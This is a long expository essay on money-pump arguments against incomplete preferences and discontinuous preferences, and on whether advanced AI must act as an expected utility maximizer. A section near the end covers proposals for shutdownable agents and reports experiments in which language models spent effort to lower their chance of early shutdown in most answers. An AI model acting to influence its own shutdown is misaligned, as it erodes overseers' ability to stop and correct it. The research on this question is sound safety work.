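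This tree, the Precaution Money Pump, uses two more sourings. A⁻⁻ is the egg minus two dollars, and B⁻ is the album minus a dollar. The agent has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album, but always prefers to pay less for the same thing. It starts with A, and knows that it will have up to four choices:

1. Take A⁻, or continue.
2. Take A⁻⁻, or continue.
3. Take B, or continue.
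4. Take B⁻, or keep A.

Each time the agent takes something, the offers end. Backward induction with precaution goes as follows:

- At the fourth choice, the agent has a gap between A and B⁻, so it might take either.
- At the third, continuing could lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. It therefore takes B.
- At the second, it is in effect choosing between A⁻⁻ and B. It has a gap between them, so it might take either.
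- At the first, continuing could lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and can't lead to anything it prefers to A⁻. It therefore takes A⁻.

The agent pays a dollar to keep an egg that it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. If its preferences still have gaps when the payments are larger, the exploiter can add earlier choices to the tree and charge much more at the start.

Unlike in the Upfront Money Pump, backward induction does not always recommend a choice that ends the tree, since the agent might continue at the second choice. Gustafsson can still avoid assuming that an agent trusts itself after an irrational choice. He argues by contradiction in three stages:

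1. Suppose the agent can reach all four choices without irrationality. It might then take B⁻ at the end, so continuing past B is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose it can reach only the first three. It would then take B at the third, and might take either A⁻⁻ or B from the second. Refusing A⁻ is therefore irrational, which is again a contradiction.
3. Suppose it can reach only the first two. It would then take A⁻⁻ at the second, and refusing A⁻ would be irrational because A⁻ is better.

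So refusing A⁻ at the start is irrational in every case.

*Money-Pump Arguments* declares ten premises for this argument. Five of them also appear in the argument against cyclic preferences: backward induction at points that the agent can reach without irrationality, unexploitability, decision-tree separability, the possibility of the decision tree, and preferential invulnerability. The other five are new:

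- *Weak insensitivity to souring.* A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. Gustafsson counts this as a stipulation.
- *Symmetry of souring sensitivity.* If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.
- *The irrationality of single sourings.* It is irrational to pass up X, knowing what is to come, and then choose X⁻ over some third option.
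- *Rational decomposition.* An irrational sequence of choices contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's preferences or beliefs are irrational.
- *Future-choice independence.* Whether a choice, preference or belief is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

The last three serve only to establish Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, so someone who finds that requirement obvious can assume it directly. The argument does not use the premise of continuity along one dimension.

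The argument requires symmetry because the tree contains sourings of both options. Gustafsson defends symmetry by saying that a gap reflects perplexity about how two things compare, and that this perplexity should work in both directions. He considers the objection that some options have no sourings. For instance, someone may be unable to compare existing with never existing, and it is hard to see how never existing could cost a dollar more. He sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that an agent could face in some decision.

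Precaution itself is harder to accept, because the agent would be guarding against its own later choices. It pays a dollar because it might otherwise pay two, or might turn down the free album and later pay a dollar for it. But it could refuse every offer and keep the egg, or refuse the first two and take the album, and neither plan would ever conflict with its preferences.

### Thornley's policy

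Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it has previously turned down. He claims that this policy makes the agent immune to every money pump for completeness. He also argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can use backward induction.

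His proof uses a tree in which the agent can take X, or continue and choose between Y and Z:

1. Suppose the agent continues. If it preferred X to both Y and Z, backward induction would have led it to take X. So at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. The policy could therefore conflict with the agent's preferences only by ruling out one option and leaving another that the agent likes less. Suppose it rules out Y, because X ≻ Y, and leaves Z, although Y ≻ Z.
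3. By transitivity, X ≻ Z.
4. So X is better than both Y and Z, which contradicts step 1.

As Thornley says, the proof is easy to generalize to larger trees, but the agent then has to take the policy into account when it looks ahead. Suppose it can take V, then W, and finally has to choose between Y and Z. It prefers V to Z and W to Y, and has gaps between all the other pairs. If it passes up both V and W, the policy rules out Y, which is worse than W, and Z, which is worse than V, so it has no permitted option left. An agent that considered only the options ahead might pass up both V and W, because Z is still ahead when it passes up W, and Z is not worse than W.

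The agent can avoid the problem by picking an option at the start and heading for it, as long as it prefers nothing else in the tree to that option. A finite tree always contains such an option if the agent's strict preferences have no cycles. The agent will not have turned down anything better along the way, so the policy never rules the option out. Nothing better lies ahead either, so taking it never conflicts with a preference. In the example, the agent could take either V or W.

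In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent following the policy can't swap B for A⁻ once it has given up A, so it ends up with A or B.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the policy changes the later choices. If the agent refuses A⁻, it can't take A⁻⁻. If it also refuses B, it can't take B⁻, so it keeps A. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B. Neither is worse than A⁻, and A is better, so precaution no longer gives the agent a reason to pay. Under Gustafsson's more general rule of precautionary backward induction, accepting A⁻ is now irrational.

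The policy does not guarantee this result by itself. At the first offer the agent has turned nothing down, so the policy does not exclude A⁻. An agent certain that it would later choose B might compare A⁻ only with B, find a preferential gap between them, and take A⁻. To prevent this, the agent must also reject any option that is worse than one it could still get by following the policy. An agent does this automatically if it aims for an option with nothing better in the decision tree.

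### The premise that Thornley denies

Thornley's policy conflicts with decision-tree separability. Once the agent holds B in the Single-Souring Money Pump, its only remaining options are B and A⁻. Separability implies that having given up A cannot affect whether taking A⁻ is irrational, but under the policy it does.

Gustafsson considers a similar objection, that giving up A seems reasonable if the agent is certain it will break the tie in favour of B. He replies that his argument for precaution does not rely on any assumption about what the agent expects, so certainty makes no difference. The objection would succeed if it were irrational to break the tie in any other way, but that contradicts separability, which he defends in his argument against resolute choice.

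His defence is less convincing here than it was for independence. A resolute agent with Allais preferences may have to keep a gamble when it would prefer a sure million. The agent with incomplete preferences never has to act against a preference in this way. It prefers neither B nor A⁻ to the other, so it gives up nothing by letting its earlier choice decide between them. Gustafsson would say that A is a sunk cost and should not matter once it is gone. But the usual complaint about sunk costs is that they lead people to reject something better, and here the agent has no better option to reject.

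An irrational choice also need not lead to a loss. Suppose Gustafsson is right that the agent acts irrationally when it swaps A for B, even if it is certain to stop there. It still ends up with B, which is not worse than A by its own standards. Premise 1 of the coherence argument is about dominated strategies, and this agent has not pursued one. A defender of premise 1 would have to show that an agent can't follow the policy or would lose something by following it, not just that rationality doesn't require the policy.

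### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's proof concerns a small tree with no chance events, but Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains more general results. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it. He calls it opportunistic if it also avoids non-forcing ones, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic.

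He assumes strong acyclicity, also known as Suzumura consistency, instead of transitivity. Bradley (2015) had argued in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires no more than this. Bradley also proposed a rule for choosing with such preferences, called strong maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than some other option, then any option that is exactly as good as one already eliminated. Bradley shows that this rule always leaves something to choose if and only if preferences are strongly acyclic. If preferences are transitive, the second step eliminates nothing further, because any option exactly as good as a worse option is itself worse.

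Petersen adds a tie-breaking condition and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent picks a currently acceptable plan that was not strictly dominated earlier. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent holding B currently finds both B and A⁻ acceptable. But A⁻ is worse than A, which was available earlier, so the agent keeps B. Like Thornley's policy, the rule makes the past matter only when the agent's present preferences don't determine the choice.

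Several of the propositions combine the rule with backward induction. Backward induction does not determine what an agent will do when it prefers neither of two options, so it needs adjusting for agents with gaps. Petersen uses a procedure that Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. The agent splits the problem into cases, one for each way it might choose between such options, solves each case, and then picks the solution it likes best.

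| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopically, by strong maximality | None | No forcing money pump works |
| 2 | Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | None | The agent gets only what strong maximality allowed at the start, and could get any of it |
| 3 | Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it | Plans acceptable at the start stay acceptable, and no others become so |
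| 4 | By backward induction with strong maximality | None needed | Opportunism can fail |
| 5 | By backward induction with Dynamic Strong Maximality | None | The agent gets something that strong maximality allowed at the start |
| 6 | By backward induction with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Probabilities may depend on the agent's plans | The agent carries out only the best plans that are feasible for it |

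The results under uncertainty represent the agent with a set of desirability functions but precise probabilities, much like the representation with many utility functions. Some of the proofs also rely on conditions Petersen defines, including that the agent's preferences stay stable as it moves through the tree. Proposition 6 even covers cases where someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction beforehand. He gives no formal proof for resolute agents, since they carry out whatever plan they judged acceptable at the start.

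Petersen attributes Proposition 4, a negative result, to the fact that backward induction compares options locally, while strong maximality can give a different result when more options are compared. For example, suppose Z ≻ Y and Y ~ X, with a gap between X and Z. The agent can take Z, or continue and choose between X and Y. If it would choose Y, it prefers to take Z. If it would choose X, the gap between X and Z means it may continue and end up with X. But strong maximality applied to all three options excludes X, because X is only as good as Y, and Y is worse than Z.

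It is debatable whether this agent has lost anything, since it doesn't prefer Z to X. The example also depends on intransitive preferences, because if the agent's preferences were transitive, it would prefer Z to X. So the example gives little support to the claim that gaps alone lead to losses. The guarantee holds again if Dynamic Strong Maximality replaces strong maximality (Proposition 5).

Proposition 2 refutes premise 1 if the premise means that every agent with incomplete preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies. An agent that lacks a preference between two options, and still lacks one when one of them is made slightly worse, is not an expected utility maximizer. Yet if it follows Petersen's rule in a tree without uncertainty, it never ends up with less than it could have had. Incomplete preferences do not by themselves protect an agent, though, and one that settles each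 choice at random could lose in the Single-Souring Money Pump.

### Bales's objection

The philosopher Adam Bales also rejected the coherence argument in 2023, but for a different reason. He divides it into two claims, that an exploitability argument supports each axiom and that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation. Citing Gustafsson, he accepts that exploitability arguments exist for completeness, transitivity and independence. But he thinks the claim about the axioms fails because nobody has found such an argument for continuity.

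Bales defines an exploitability argument as one showing that anyone who violates an axiom can be offered trades that lead to a guaranteed loss. If Thornley and Petersen are right, he concedes too much about completeness. The Single-Souring Money Pump does not guarantee a loss, and the Precaution Money Pump guarantees one only for an agent that follows Gustafsson's precaution and does not let its past choices break ties.

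Bales also disputes the claim that advanced systems will avoid exploitation, which rests on the argument that developers will work hard to make their systems capable and that being exploitable makes a system less capable. Even a forcing money pump for completeness would therefore leave the prediction about machines in doubt. He suggests that we could instead model such systems with a theory that drops both completeness and continuity, but he worries that it might constrain their preferences too little for us to predict much about how they will behave.

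## Would an agent with incomplete preferences have reason to complete them?

An agent might do better without preferential gaps even if they don't force it into losses. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?*, which reverses a view Wentworth had defended in 2019. He had pointed out that a market can be impossible to exploit even though the market as a whole has gaps in its preferences. He suggested thinking of any such system as a committee of utility maximizers, each of which can veto a trade. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. The members can agree in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and all of them can expect to gain by doing so.

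### The pizza contract

In the essay's example, John and David have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

They will get a few offers, each to replace their current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, because his utility would fall from 2 to 1, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, because his would fall from 3 to 2. They also veto both swaps in reverse. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

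They could sign a contract before any offers arrive, in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both of them gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they have a 1/4 chance of starting with mushroom and a 3/4 chance of starting with anchovy, and will get one offer, equally likely to be any of the five toppings. They then have a 5 per cent chance of being able to swap mushroom for anchovy and a 15 per cent chance of being able to swap anchovy for pepperoni. David gains 2 from the first swap and loses 1 from the second, so he loses 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 on average under the contract and should refuse to sign.

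Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. John still gives up his veto for certain, but David has only a 1/3 chance of losing his, decided by a random draw as soon as they sign. Each swap now happens 5 per cent of the time, so the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. On net, the contract moves 5 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them prefer, so each gains 0.05 on average.

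### The general claim

Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any system that moves between finitely many states and accepts a swap only if it prefers the new state. They call its preferences strongly incomplete if there are states X, X⁺ and Y such that it prefers X⁺ to X but has no preference between Y and either of them. In other words, the system has a gap that survives a change for the worse. They claim that such a system can add preferences at random in a way that only moves probability from less preferred states to more preferred ones. The argument has five steps:

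1. Let p be the probability that the system starts accepting swaps from X to Y, and q the probability that it starts accepting swaps from Y to X⁺.
2. Raising p makes Y more frequent and raising q makes Y less frequent, in both cases without jumps. If p and q are both 0, Y is as frequent as it was originally.
3. Set p and q to 1. If Y is now more frequent than it was originally, keep q at 1 and lower p. When p reaches 0, Y is less frequent than originally, so by the intermediate value theorem some p in between restores the original frequency.
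4. If Y is instead less frequent when both are 1, keep p at 1 and lower q until the frequency is right.
5. Y is now as frequent as before, so the net effect is to replace some X with X⁺.

If a system's preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. Suppose the system has s ≻ t and no preference between s and s′. It must then rank s′ against t, or the three states would make its preferences strongly incomplete. It can't prefer t to s′, since by transitivity it would then prefer s to s′. So s′ ≻ t. States between which the system has no preference therefore form groups, the system ranks the groups in order, and we can give each group its own utility. In the pizza example, if David keeps his veto after the draw, the pair still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. But they now prefer both to mushroom, so anchovy and pepperoni can have the same utility.

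Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system that has them can always gain by adding preferences until it becomes a utility maximizer. However, the utility function they construct only orders states. It does not show that the system ranks lotteries by expected utility, which would also require independence. Even if their argument succeeds, it therefore establishes less than premise 1 of the coherence argument.

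### Problems with the argument

Wentworth and Lorell describe the argument as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone will make it rigorous. They list several problems themselves:

- *Myopic trading.* John and David judge each offer only by the pizza it would give them, but they sign a contract for the sake of later offers. This combination makes sense if something else sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or a training process.
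- *Effects on later trades.* Having pepperoni instead of mushroom changes which later swaps the pair will accept. And if offers were for particular swaps, and many vegetarians wanted to give up sausage for mushroom, mushroom would be worth more than its utility suggests. The argument should therefore use the value of each topping including what it might be traded for. But that value changes with time and new information, so the contract would have to be a policy, not a fixed ranking.
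- *Different beliefs.* If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both would accept. Bets or insurance might help.

The argument can also fail when some swaps have no chance of happening. If John and David are sure to start with mushroom and will get only one offer, their current vetoes ensure that they never end up with anchovy. If there were any chance of John giving up his veto, they would sometimes end up with anchovy, and David's concession could not offset this because the swap he would allow could never happen. A formal version of the claim therefore needs a condition that excludes such cases.

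In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument considers only one way of choosing. Suppose an agent knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it avoids dominated plans, it will make at least the first swap, so it won't end up with mushroom and doesn't need a contract. If the agent doesn't know about the second swap, it may miss out on pepperoni. But it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

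Thornley concludes that the argument is really about a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Even then, completing the preferences helps only if the designer expects some opportunities more than others. Suppose the agent will have to choose between X and Y. Either taking Y would lead to an offer of X⁺, or taking X would lead to an offer of Y⁺, and the two cases are equally likely. If the agent takes X with probability r, it misses a sure improvement with probability ½r + ½(1−r), which is ½ whatever r is.

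Wentworth replied that even a far-sighted agent may not know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that such an agent can assign probabilities to them, and treat a swap to anchovy as a lottery between keeping anchovy and later getting pepperoni. This seems right, but it makes planning look much like signing a contract. In the example with one offer, an agent that shared John and David's preferences and planned before knowing its starting pizza would see that the randomized contract beats vetoing both swaps, and would adopt that plan or another undominated one. So planning itself might complete the agent's preferences, even without a contract or anyone to bargain with.

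### Does repeated choice close the gaps?

Petersen's rule for avoiding losses lets earlier options break ties, so an agent that follows it might, after enough choices, behave just like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and addresses it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

Petersen first considers an agent that knows its decision tree, including the probabilities of any chance events. This agent chooses a whole plan at the start. Its later choices carry out that plan and don't shrink the set of plans that were acceptable when it chose. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. Petersen describes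 this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

He does prove theorems about agents that are unaware of part of the tree, so that an apparent final outcome turns out to be another choice. If the extra choices involve only options the agent already knew about, they don't restrict it any further, but new options can. Suppose the agent turns down a Fabergé egg for a wedding album, and someone then unexpectedly offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has a gap between the album and the egg minus a dollar, but it must refuse the swap because it could have had the egg without paying.

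Petersen proves a limit to this. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. Roughly, these are the best options in each class. The proof assumes transitive preferences and a tree with no chance events. It doesn't cover the pizza example, where the toppings don't fall into such classes. The pair can compare cheese with mushroom and cheese with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy.

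### Choosing either, or trading neither

In the discussion of Petersen's results, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought this makes trammelling happen all at once rather than preventing it. Petersen replied that the plans acceptable at the start show which outcomes the agent has no preference between, and that choosing one doesn't create a preference for it.

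An example based on one of Petersen's shows what each of them means. An agent has a gap between concerts and plays, whatever the seats, but prefers good seats to ordinary ones. On Monday it can have an ordinary seat at a concert or a good seat at a play. On Tuesday it can have a good seat at a concert or an ordinary seat at a play. Three plans are acceptable: two concerts, two plays, or a play followed by a concert. The remaining plan, a concert followed by a play, gives it ordinary seats at both when it could have had good seats at both.

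No complete ranking makes all three plans acceptable, which supports Petersen. Such a ranking would have to rank an ordinary concert seat equal to a good play seat, and a good concert seat equal to an ordinary play seat, which is impossible if good seats are better. But two other facts support Wentworth. An agent that goes to the concert on Monday has to go to the concert on Tuesday too, despite the gap in its preferences, and each plan on its own fits some complete ranking.

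His point holds quite generally. Suppose an agent's gaps come from disagreement between finitely many utility functions, like John's and David's, and that it can randomize. In any finite decision tree, every undominated plan then maximizes the expected value of some weighted average of those functions. This follows from the same geometry as the complete class theorem. The randomized pizza contract, for example, maximizes an average that counts David's utilities twice as much as John's, which makes anchovy and pepperoni equally good. An observer who saw the agent act in only one tree could not tell it from an expected utility maximizer. The gaps would show only in how it would act in other trees, where different weights could fit its behaviour.

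Petersen had told another commenter that a description of an agent's preferences should help to predict what it will do, and that incomplete preferences can predict better than complete ones. The commenter agreed, but said that designers want an agent that behaves differently from one with complete preferences. If complete preferences can always explain the behaviour afterwards, the commenter argued, a designer might as well build an agent that has them. Petersen separately told Wentworth that a choice between lotteries depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences, so it reveals little about the preferences alone.

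Petersen and Wentworth also understand gaps differently. Petersen, like Thornley, takes a gap to mean that the agent may choose either option. Wentworth usually takes it to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other. On Wentworth's reading, an agent with mushroom refuses anchovy and may miss out on pepperoni, so it has something to gain from a contract. On Petersen's reading, the agent can accept anchovy and go on to pepperoni, but then the gap no longer ensures that it keeps mushroom.

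This matters for shutdown. Wentworth wants an agent that never spends resources on getting its shutdown button pressed or left alone, but does spend them on better results within each case. His main question was whether a capable agent with many options could behave this way while following Petersen's rule. A third participant doubted it, arguing that if an agent could reach a better state with the button unpressed by first passing through a state with it pressed, it would have to either give up a guaranteed gain or interfere with the button. Petersen replied that his rule was only one part of the design and that Thornley's other conditions would determine how the agent acted. He had not yet worked out formally how his rule and those conditions fit together.

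### Thornley's proposal for agents that accept shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the current version of the proposal. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories, or possible lives, that end in shutdown at the same time. The proposal needs the resulting gaps in the agent's preferences to last, because an agent that closed them would come to prefer some shutdown times to others and might give up something else to bring them about. Thornley argues that the agent can keep its gaps and still avoid money pumps through resolute choice. For an engineer, resolute choice only has to be possible, even if philosophers may call it irrational. He defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, partly because it isn't always obvious which option is the status quo.

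Choosing at random whether to allow shutdown would be dangerous, but Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world won't face that choice, because it will see some chance of being shut down at any given time whatever it does. Its preferences among options like these are complete. It maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different shutdown times, as if it were certain that it couldn't affect them. If an agent has such preferences, it has no reason to strike the kind of bargain Wentworth worried about, because it judges an action by what it would achieve given each shutdown time, and changing the odds of those times improves none of these results.

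An agent with no reason to complete its preferences may also have no reason to keep them incomplete. In his 2023 discussion with Wentworth, Thornley acknowledged that an agent may be indifferent to completing its preferences, because turning a gap into a preference never makes it do anything that it now disprefers. He had not found a way around this. The gaps may therefore persist only if training maintains them.

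Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a training method that gives a model less reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results with language models, so they reran those experiments. The paper's October 2026 update covers four language models. In one test question, the model has to summarize a legal case and has a 65 per cent chance of being shut down early. Its work would score 3 if it is shut down early and 9 if it is not. It can spend time writing a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but this would lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but makes the work worse at either shutdown time, so an agent of Thornley's kind would not write it.

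After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B paid to influence its shutdown in 87 per cent of answers to such questions, compared with 68 per cent after training with the new method. The figure for Gemma 4 12B fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. The other two models improved about as much as Qwen, but all four still paid in roughly two thirds of their answers or more. The new method shifts behaviour in the intended direction, but these models are still far from neutral about when they are shut down.

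Neutrality can also lead an agent to forgo gains. Thorstad describes a game in which an agent collects coins and can extend its run from two steps to five by pressing a button. The longer run lets it collect more coins, but a fully neutral agent extends the run only half the time, however many coins it would gain. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length.

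## What follows if the continuity axiom is dropped?

*Money-Pump Arguments* introduces continuity with an agent that prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. These preferences violate continuity, which requires that some high enough chance of two bars, with death otherwise, be better than one bar for certain. The agent can satisfy the other three axioms without maximizing expected utility, and no money pump can force it into a sure loss.

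### Survival first, candy second

We can give each outcome a pair of numbers, one for survival and one for candy. Death gets (0, 0), one bar gets (1, 1) and two bars get (1, 2). The utility of a lottery is the pair of averages. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher survival number and uses the candy number only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, and an agent with such preferences is called a lexical agent. A gamble on two bars with a one-in-a-million chance of death has utility (0.999999, 1.999998), so the agent prefers one bar for certain.

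These preferences are complete, because any two pairs are either equal or ranked by the first number on which they differ. They are also transitive, as alphabetical order is. They satisfy independence because mixing the same third lottery into both sides multiplies each difference by the same positive probability, so the same number still determines the ranking and the ranking doesn't change.

But no ordinary utility function fits these preferences. If two bars have a higher utility than one, a gamble on two bars has a higher expected utility than one bar for certain once the risk of death is small enough. For example, if death has utility 0, one bar 999,999 and two bars 1,000,000, an expected-utility maximizer would accept a one-in-two-million chance of death to get the second bar.

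Even without the requirement to average, no function can give every lottery a real-valued score that matches the agent's ranking. Suppose one did. For each survival probability s above 0, an s chance of two bars would score higher than an s chance of one bar, leaving an interval between the two scores. These intervals could not overlap, since the agent always prefers a better chance of survival. Each interval would contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of s. That is impossible because the fractions, unlike the values of s, can be listed one after another.

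### What the other three axioms imply

Hausner proved in 1954 that expected utility theory still holds without continuity if utilities can be vectors. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if, for some number d, each outcome can be given a list of d utilities so that the agent ranks lotteries by comparing their average lists lexicographically, using each later utility only to break ties in the earlier ones. If d is 1, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The lower utilities are less uniquely determined than the top one. For example, if the first utility measures survival and the second measures candy, adding 100 times the survival utility to the candy utility changes no preference.

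The statement holds for finitely many outcomes, but with infinitely many there may be no finite d. An example is an endless series of prizes, each so much better than the one before it that any chance of winning it, with nothing otherwise, is preferred to getting the previous prize for certain. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) describes the larger spaces of utilities that Hausner and Wendel introduced in 1952, which can handle such cases.

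The theorem also uses a stronger form of independence than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs: X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z. Suppose an agent puts survival first, and cares about candy only when it faces some risk of death. It is indifferent between one bar and two when survival is certain, but prefers a 90 per cent chance of two bars to a 90 per cent chance of one, with death otherwise. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and the weaker form of independence, which requires only that mixing preserve strict preferences, but no list of utilities fits its preferences.

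A single number can replace a list if the number system includes an infinitesimal, ε. Death then gets 0, one bar gets 1 + ε, and two bars get 1 + 2ε. Such a system is called non-Archimedean because no finite number of εs adds up to 1. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* traces later work from Hausner to Hammond.

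*Math appendix for "Why you must maximize expected utility"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves the main step for finitely many outcomes. Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof, it uses M(p), a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. The gamble improves as p rises.

1. Every outcome o has a threshold u(o). M(p) is worse than o when p is below the threshold and better when p is above it. At the threshold itself, M(p) could be better, worse or exactly as good. Continuity would guarantee that it is exactly as good.
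2. Suppose the average threshold is higher for lottery L than for L′. Replace each outcome in L with an M(p) just below its threshold, and each outcome in L′ with one just above. These changes make L no better and L′ no worse, but if they are small enough, L still has the higher total chance of the best outcome. So L ≻ L′.
3. Call L "much better" than L′ if it would still be better after any small enough change to the probabilities in both. This is true exactly when L has the higher average threshold. The relation "much better" therefore satisfies all four axioms, and u is its utility function.

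In the candy example, any risk of death makes a gamble worse than one bar, so the threshold for one bar is 1. Two bars also get 1 and death gets 0, so u measures only survival.

The proof gives only the top level. Applying the same reasoning to differences between lotteries that tie on u gives the next one. These differences form a space of lower dimension, where independence still holds. Each repetition lowers the dimension again, so with n outcomes there are at most n − 1 levels.

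### Gustafsson's two pumps

If the other axioms hold, continuity can fail in two ways. The candy agent is what Gustafsson calls a lexi-pessimist, which won't accept any risk of the worst outcome, however likely something better is. A lexi-optimist would give up a good outcome for even the smallest chance of the best one.

The pump against the candy agent works like this:

1. The agent prefers two bars to one by some margin, so it also prefers one and a half bars to one.
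2. It prefers one bar for certain to any gamble that risks death, so by transitivity it also prefers one and a half bars for certain.
3. It starts with a lottery that gives it two bars, but with a one-in-a-billion chance of death. It will pay half a bar to remove the risk, and would pay the same if the risk were one in a trillion, or smaller still.

Suppose an optimistic agent would rather have any chance of everlasting life, however small, than $100. It will pay $50 for a one-in-a-billion chance, and just as much for one in a trillion. An exploiter who sells it either chance will almost certainly keep the money and give nothing in return.

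Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument" because the agent always gets something for its payment. The exploiter must run some risk of having to deliver. That risk can be as small as the exploiter likes but not zero, because with no risk the agent would have nothing to buy and would refuse to pay.

He therefore needs an extra premise, limit unexploitability. Roughly, it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily unlikely to make any difference. He accepts that this may be less plausible than the premise he uses elsewhere, which concerns paying for something the agent could have kept for free. In any one decision tree, the chance of a difference is some definite number, and the agent need not suffer a sure loss. The irrationality therefore lies in a pattern of choices across a series of trees.

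*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* argues that offering a lottery requires a physical way to produce an event with the right probability, and that for small enough probabilities there may be none. The post is about a different money pump, but the point applies here too. An exploiter that can't reduce the risk below some limit can't get arbitrarily close to a sure profit.

A deeper objection is that an agent with an infinitely strong preference for A over C ought to accept such trades. Gustafsson replies that it would then give up any finite amount for a tiny change in probability, which seems fanatical. The candy agent, for example, could give up half a bar forty times, halving the same risk each time. It would lose 20 bars to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk to less than one in a billion trillion. But Gustafsson acknowledges that infinite differences in preference might justify this,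 and he finds his argument compelling only if the agent has no rationally permissible differences of this kind.

If there are finitely many outcomes, Hausner's theorem implies that an agent that violates continuity but satisfies the other axioms must have an infinite difference somewhere in its preferences. The money-pump argument for continuity is therefore persuasive only if there is a separate reason to think infinite differences are irrational.

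### Lexical agents avoid dominated strategies

Gustafsson himself mentions a rule that violates only continuity and can't be pumped for a sure loss, which he credits to Kacper Kowalczyk. Under this rule, the agent prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, then breaks ties by the chance of the second worst, and so on.

The same is true of lexical agents in general. In any finite decision tree with known probabilities, independence implies that improving a choice the agent might face later improves the whole plan, so backward induction leads to a plan with the best average list of utilities. The agent therefore never follows a dominated plan, since the plan that dominates it has a better average list.

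Shakerinava and colleagues prove a related result about Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. In a finite process with suitable discounting of later rewards, a lexical agent always has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. An agent that maximizes one quantity subject to a limit on another may have to randomize, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. An example is an agent that maximizes deliveries while keeping the chance of a crash to at most 1 per cent. They trace the difference to independence, which only the constrained agent violates.

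Premise 1 of the coherence argument, read literally, is therefore false for continuity. The counterexample is simpler than those for independence and completeness, because the lexical agent doesn't need resolute choice or a rule about options it has turned down.

### How close is a lexical agent to an ordinary maximizer?

A defender of premise 1 can reply that the exception hardly matters. For any finite list of lotteries, an ordinary utility function can reproduce a lexical agent's ranking. Suppose the agent can get at most ten bars, and any two unequal chances of survival differ by at least one in a million. A function that assigns 1 to each bar and more than 10 million to survival will then rank the lotteries as the agent does. An observer who saw only finitely many choices could therefore not tell the agent from an expected utility maximizer. With preferential gaps, by contrast, three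 pizza toppings are enough to produce a pattern that no utility function fits.

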